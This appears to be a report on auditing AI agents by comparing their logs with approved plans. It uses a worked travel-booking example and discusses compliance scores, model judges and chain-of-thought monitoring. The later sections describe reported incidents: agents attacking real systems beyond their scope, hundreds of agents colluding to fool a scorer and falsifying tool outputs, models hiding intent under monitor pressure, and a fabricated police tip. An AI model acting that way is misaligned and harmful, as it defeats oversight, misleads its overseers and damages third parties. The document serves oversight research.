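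Each rule κ<sub>i</sub> has a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

For the trip, an auditor might write four rules:

| Rule | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel only after the flight | 2 | satisfied |
| Send the itinerary only after steps 4, 5 and 6 | 3 | violated |
| Make payments only for approved steps | 5 | violated |
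| Send the itinerary eventually | 1 | satisfied |

The score is 1 − 8/11, or 0.27. Swapping the hotel and the registration has no effect on it because no rule covers their order. The score is low because the weights in this case give payments the most weight.

The harness can also enforce some rules by blocking an action before it happens. When the agent tries to send the itinerary, there is still no transfer, so the harness can refuse the call. It can't enforce the last rule this way, because the agent might still send the itinerary before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this kind only afterwards.

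They tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so the correct sequence was always known. In the first setting, the harness only scored the finished run. In the second, it issued a warning and blocked any call that broke a rule, but let the call through if the model repeated it. In the third, it kept blocking such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score.

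| Model | Scoring only | Block and warn | Block and eventually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five of the seven models, all except the two that already had the highest scores. Stopping the run gave the lowest score for three models, though the paper's text gives the number as four. A stopped agent can't recover from its mistake or complete the remaining steps. With real bookings, stopping halfway might also leave the researcher with a flight and no hotel.

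Blocking can also fail if the agent looks for a different unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling transactions in which 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. They treat this result as tentative because it comes from a single study.

The models most often broke rules about order. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15 per cent of the checks on the overall sequence but gave the correct answer 94 per cent of the time. Qwen3-Next had a higher compliance score but answered correctly 43 per cent of the time, so ranking the two models by their answers would reverse their order on compliance.

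Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reinforcement learning. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to the ideal trajectory. On kinds of procedure excluded from training, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy also rose by about 38 percentage points when familiar procedures used tools with new names. Across all tests, the trained model averaged 9 tool calls per run, down from 50.

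These gains suggest that the model learned something about following procedures in general. But correct answers also earned a reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the higher accuracy came from rewarding compliance. The experiment used one small model and artificial tools. The model still never solved the procedure that combined nested loops with branches.

An answer can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reason. One of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires every file name, identifier or number in an answer to appear in something a tool returned. The rule would catch an invented hotel address in the itinerary, but an itinerary with no details would pass. In their tests, larger models did better when told to answer only from evidence, but most of the improvement came from refusals, which contained nothing to check.

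### Checking what each step achieved

Rules about order don't establish that a step worked. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step's preconditions and expected results using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before a run, Lean checks whether earlier steps would supply everything a later step needs if each step worked as described. After a failed run, the system searches the trajectory for the first step that didn't work as described. Lean handles conditions with exact definitions, ordinary programs handle checks such as whether a web address works, and a language model judges conditions that are stated only in prose.

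In one example, an agent fixed the visible symptom of a bug and reported that the fix was verified, although some tests still failed. The system traced the failure to the verification step and rewrote that step to require the agent to follow the error back to its cause and run the relevant tests. The next attempt succeeded. A coverage score would have counted verification as done in the first attempt, because the agent did carry out the step.

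Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed the check before execution with those that failed it. Across five models, the passing workflows had a higher success rate, by 14.8 percentage points on difficult software bugs and 9.1 points on questions about AI papers, an average of 11.9. The comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows for each kind of task. The passing ones also tended to have better instructions for retrying, so the formal check may have identified good workflows without causing their success.

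A language model wrote the preconditions and expected results. The researchers reviewed 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found errors in 36, or 2.5 per cent. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. The conditions were far more accurate than the PDDL translations described earlier, though here the model was describing one step at a time.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can read the log and decide questions that no rule can settle, such as whether a restaurant suits a client dinner. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work, including how good its plan was, how closely it followed the plan and how it used tools. Together, judges based on Claude Sonnet 4 found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in 59 trajectories. A single judge with one general prompt found at most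 154.

The judge for plan adherence found 58 of the 65 adherence errors, a recall of 0.89. Its precision was only 0.52 because it also flagged 53 things that human labelers hadn't marked as adherence errors. Jia and colleagues suggest that the low precision partly reflects real errors that people had missed. However, their accuracy figures are consistent with counting only the 281 known errors, so the 53 seem to be real errors that people had put in another category, such as using a tool badly. If so, the judge was better at finding errors than at classifying them, which may be enough when a person reviews every flag.

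The adherence judge's scores matched human scores 86 per cent of the time on a three-point scale. Across five repeated runs, its scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues criticize judges of this kind as expensive and potentially unstable. Instability is less of a concern for this judge, though a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time.

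In 41 of 50 cases, Aghzal and colleagues agreed with a model's decision about whether a step had achieved its intended result. At that rate, a judge would get all seven steps of the trip right only about a quarter of the time, if its errors were independent. An auditor should therefore use code to check prices, dates and order.

### Sorting the differences in the Lisbon run

The list of differences for the trip is short enough to examine in full:

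| Difference | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Registration came before the hotel | none, since neither step needs the other | ignore |
| No airport transfer or cost estimate | the researcher has no car, and the estimate is missing | complete both steps |
| Itinerary sent without steps 4 and 6 | two broken dependencies; the itinerary is incomplete or wrong | correct and resend |
| Insurance bought without approval | €45 spent outside the plan | tell the researcher and try to cancel |

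The insurance may matter most, even though it lowered the overall adherence score by only 0.03. The flight, hotel and registration cost €1,400, and the insurance brings the total to €1,445. The €60 transfer would bring that to €1,505, which is over the researcher's limit, so buying the insurance has made the approved plan unaffordable. It also shows that the agent can spend money on things the researcher never agreed to, which would be a concern even if the insurance had cost €5.

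To assess consequences, the auditor can ask whether each difference broke a dependency, exceeded an approved limit, affected someone else or can't be undone. If every answer is no, the difference can usually stay at the bottom of the list. The answers can also change the order. For example, if the insurer offers a full refund and the flight lands tomorrow, arranging the missing transfer is more urgent.

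### When a revision hides a departure

Now suppose that after sending the itinerary, the agent writes a new version of the plan:

```
version 2:  flight, registration, hotel, insurance, dinner, itinerary
```

The run scores a perfect 1 against this version on PPC, POC, PPF and alignment fitness. The plan now includes the insurance and no longer includes the transfer or the cost estimate, so an auditor who keeps only the latest plan can't detect any of the departures. The agent needn't have intended to hide anything, since a model asked to update a plan may simply describe what has happened.

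Comparing everything with the first plan would instead flag bookings that an approved revision called for. The version numbers in the log prevent both mistakes. The insurance purchase came before version 2, so it remains a departure from version 1.

If the agent had added insurance to the plan before buying it, the purchase would match the active plan. The auditor would then have to check whether the researcher had approved the revision and whether anything in the log justified it. An unapproved revision that permits a new payment is at least as serious as an unplanned payment, but the auditor won't find it by comparing actions with the active plan. The auditor also has to compare each plan with the previous one and with the approved limits.

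An auditor should also check the steps that a revision removes. If version 2 drops the transfer because the hotel offers a free shuttle, the auditor can record the step as replaced and check that the shuttle exists. If there is no reason for the change, the transfer should stay on the list of differences.

Published adherence figures can be misleading if they don't specify which version of the plan they use. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the sequential executor, which revises its plan after each step, completed 100 per cent of its planned steps on the household tasks with all three models. If the count used the revised plans, a perfect score would be almost guaranteed. The hierarchical executor completed its whole plan on 30 to 41 per cent of the tasks, yet it solved more tasks than the sequential executor with every model.

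The methods differ in how well they handle revision. Jia and colleagues' adherence judge compares actions with replanned steps as well as original ones, and their plan-quality judge checks whether a new plan deals with the problem that prompted it. AgentLTL uses a set of rules fixed before the run, which Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge as a limitation. For the Lisbon agent, the fixed rules could cover the budget, the permitted recipients and the need for approval, which should not change when the plan is revised. The harness could regenerate the rules about particular bookings for each approved version of the plan, and keep the old rules for judging actions taken before the change.

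## What a match or a mismatch shows about the agent

The auditor now has a sorted list of differences between the Lisbon log and the plan. The researcher wants to know whether to let this agent book the next trip. The list is only part of the answer, because an agent can follow its plan and still do harm, or depart from it for a good reason.

### Four questions about one run

An audit can ask four separate questions about a run, and each needs different evidence:

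| Question | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Did the actions fit the plan? | the log with the active plan |
| Did the plan fit the instructions? | the plan with the request and the approved limits |
| Does the plan give the agent's real reasons? | the stated reasons with whatever drove the choice |
| Was the result good? | the outcome with what the researcher needed |

Adherence scores cover only the first question. The answers can differ in ways that mislead an auditor, as in these invented cases:

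| Case | Fits plan | Plan fits instructions | Real reasons | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "reserve the client dinner", the agent sends the restaurant the client's medical notes to explain an allergy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The restaurant turns out to be closed, so the agent reserves a similar one next door without revising the plan | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden text on hotel B's page sways the agent, which then writes a plan whose requirements only hotel B meets | yes | yes | no | perhaps |
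| The agent follows a sound plan, and a storm closes Lisbon airport | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the first case, step 5 is vague enough to cover the harmful email. The auditor matches the email to that step, finds it in the right order and sees no payment, so the run gets a perfect score. If the step had permitted only a name, a time and the number of guests, the same email would have been a mismatch.

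The second agent gets a lower score for doing what most people would want, which was to get the researcher a table for Tuesday. It should still have recorded the change.

The third case is the hardest to detect. Version numbers show when an agent has rewritten its plan after a purchase, but this agent wrote its plan before paying for anything. It had already chosen the hotel when it wrote the plan, so the plan predicted its actions perfectly and gave a respectable reason for them.

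METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes a similar distinction in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores each of 44 incidents separately for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and for the steps the agent took to conceal this. Both elements are present in 25 of them. An agent can therefore overreach without hiding it, and an auditor who looks only for concealment would miss such cases.

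### How far a match should change the researcher's mind

A match is informative only if a bad agent would probably have failed to produce one. Suppose that one agent in ten is careless, and that careful and careless agents both match a vague plan 95 per cent of the time. A match then leaves the chance that this agent is careless at 10 per cent. If the plan sets specific limits for each step, a careless agent might match it only 20 per cent of the time, and a match becomes much better evidence:

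```
chance of a careless agent, given a match
    = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95)
    = 2 per cent
```

A mismatch with the specific plan would raise the chance to 64 per cent if careful agents rarely depart from their plans, but to only 18 per cent if they match their plans just 60 per cent of the time. Agents often drift from a plan in their context, as described earlier, so a mismatch may only reflect drift, and the auditor learns more from what the agent did instead of following the plan.

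### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Nobody can directly observe why a model wrote a plan. The closest evidence comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the model's behaviour. They call it monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters, which is a weaker requirement.

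*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. These models are old. Using a hint also takes little reasoning, so a model can easily leave it out, whereas a long task gives a model more to work out in writing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors with access to reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

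During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, because they regularly wrote this in their reasoning. In September, it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed.

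Anthropic changed its view partly because of resampling experiments, in which researchers edited the evidence available to Claude Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the middle of its run. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs of a real system should have made it stop. Those signs made it acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the belief may have had some influence, but much less than its reasoning suggested.

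The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its stated assumption did affect its actions, even though the assumption was reckless.

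A fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, 87 per cent of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and 1 per cent raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party. When asked afterwards, the model consistently gave the same account. This fits an honest mistake, but a model could also consistently repeat a convenient excuse, so editing the evidence is a better test than asking again.

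An auditor can apply this test to a plan. If the Lisbon plan's stated reason for choosing hotel B is that it is within 30 minutes of the venue, the auditor can restore the planner's saved input, change the travel time to 70 minutes and run the planner several times. If the planner still chooses hotel B, perhaps with breakfast as the new stated reason, distance wasn't the real reason. The auditor can then remove other parts of the input, including the hidden text, until the choice changes. This needs the exact input and model version, and many reruns if the model's choices vary.

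### One run and the agent's usual behaviour

Resampling also showed that a single run can mislead. An internal Anthropic research model attacked real systems, realised they were real and stopped. An auditor reading the log of that run would credit the model with restraint. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.

Luck can also hide a problem. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an agent would get through five runs in a row without a problem about 31 per cent of the time. Those tests asked the model to hack into a simulated network, so the rate is little guide to how often an agent would go wrong when booking travel. But any agent that fails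 only some of the time can get through several runs without a problem, so a few good trips to Lisbon are weak evidence that the next one will go well.

### Training against a monitor

Developers could try to get more honest reasoning by penalizing a model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning and finds something bad there. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tried this at OpenAI with a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the main kinds of cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and applied enough optimization pressure, the model got better scores from the monitor but learned to hide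 its intent and still cheated at a significant rate, which made the monitor less useful.

Some developers now try to avoid this risk when designing their training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes changing a classifier used in its training environments so that it wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade monitoring. But avoiding all pressure on reasoning is difficult. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, has a section on Anthropic exposing reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

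None of these experiments trained a planner against a plan monitor, so whether the effect carries over to plans is a matter of judgement. It probably carries over to the reasons a plan gives. A model can rewrite "Hotel B is close to the venue" without changing the booking, just as it can rewrite its reasoning without changing what it does. If a monitor penalizes bad reasons, the planner can learn to write better ones for the same choice.

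The steps are harder to disguise, as long as the harness enforces them. If the harness refuses payments that aren't in the plan, a planner that omits the insurance can't buy it.

An agent rewarded for matching its own plan can also make the plan easier to match. A plan such as "Arrange the trip" would fit almost anything the agent did. Elkoussy and Perez avoided this problem by training their model on rules that it couldn't write or change. A developer who wants to train for adherence should likewise have someone other than the agent set the plan, or at least its level of detail.

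### Plans and reasoning as evidence

The main argument for relying on plans is that they predict what the agent will do. Software can check the step "Book hotel B for three nights, for no more than €450" against the hotel's confirmation and may find that the agent did something else. It can't do this with a sentence of reasoning such as "this is probably a simulation", which predicts no particular booking. A harness can also save the plan before the first action, so that any later change leaves a second version, and a person can object to the plan in time to stop it.

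A correct prediction is weaker evidence of understanding when the agent controls whether it comes true. An accurate weather forecast is evidence that the forecaster understands the weather, but an executor reads the plan and is supposed to follow it, so a match may show only that it followed instructions. A match also may not reveal the agent's motive, since an agent that prefers hotel B for its price will write the same step and make the same payment as one that prefers it because of hidden text.

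A plan is also more public than reasoning. The agent writes it for a person or program to approve, so it has a reason to include only what they would accept. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That result came from follow-up questions, not plans, but the same caution could affect a plan that needs approval. Reasoning is longer and often less guarded, so it can contain an admission that the agent would leave out of a plan.

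Reasoning is also imperfect evidence because it can persuade the reader. Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, too, accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Checking whether the agent had contacted a system outside its approved list would not depend on that reasoning.

Plans seem better for checking what an agent did, and reasoning seems better for investigating why. The Lisbon auditor should use the plan to find the insurance purchase, then test any explanation in the surrounding reasoning, whether it appears to incriminate the agent or clear it.

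### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest public investigation of agents' records concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI by Wijk and Cotra, for METR, and Greenblatt, on contract from Redwood Research. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to break into a test program using one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved that way.

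OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The main message board began on 8 July, and the attack escalated on 11 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.

The agents' reasoning revealed their motive. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw. Most of those that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI classifier found this interest in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

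The agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few agents let these doubts limit what they did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

An approved plan could have exposed the problem earlier. Suppose each agent's plan had been to study the program, build an attack through the specified flaw and submit the result, with permitted effects only on its own workspace and the target. A message to another agent on 8 July, three days before the main attack, would have been a mismatch that software could flag without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Many agents also took assignments from other agents, and the approval history would have shown which of those steps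 lacked OpenAI's approval.

But the comparison depends on accurate records of actions, and some agents falsified theirs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that the agents had deliberately altered. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor working from an altered transcript might compare the plan with an action that never happened, which is another reason to keep records where the agent can't reach them.

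The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may not have learned to worry about it because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning. The agents tampered with the part of the record that they expected a grader to check. If they had expected a grader to compare their actions with their plans, they might have tampered with the plans too.

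A plan comparison also wouldn't have revealed the motive. Checking agents one at a time would have found hundreds of separate departures from their plans without showing that the agents were working together. The comparison wouldn't have flagged the failure to alert anyone either, because an ordinary plan has no step for reporting other agents.

The investigators' conclusions also have limits. The transcripts were too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked its analysis but expect that some errors remain.

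### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe behaviour. Claude models exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around data restrictions and bypassed a web tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has found, some of which involved government websites, had minimal real-world impact. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials processed.

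In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model invented a sighting of someone "matching the description" and submitted it, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

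Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Nobody investigated the tip because the police department's system had treated the notification as spam, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. The evidence had been in the log since July, so a more detailed log wouldn't have helped unless someone or something had checked it.

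A comparison with a plan might not have helped either. If the model had planned to "complete the form on the page and submit it", its actions would have matched perfectly. The plan would also have obeyed most of the listed prohibitions, though a false tip to a murder inquiry is arguably destructive. An adherence score doesn't measure the quality of the instructions or the model's judgement, which were at fault here. Even a plan to "submit a tip to the police" would have matched whether the tip was true or invented.

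Requiring approval before the agent acted could have prevented the tip. If a rule had barred the agent from submitting anything to an outside organisation, the harness could have blocked the tip as a violation. Without such a rule, a reviewer could still have questioned the step if the plan had mentioned contacting the police. For a test that visits random pages, the reviewer would probably have to be another model, which might also see nothing wrong with filling in a form.

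Searching old records for such cases is slow and unreliable. One of the unauthorised intrusions in the September assessment took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If each run had a list of permitted effects, software could look for actions outside the list, even while the run was still going. The software would find only what the list excluded, so it would have missed the police tip if the list had no rule about forms.
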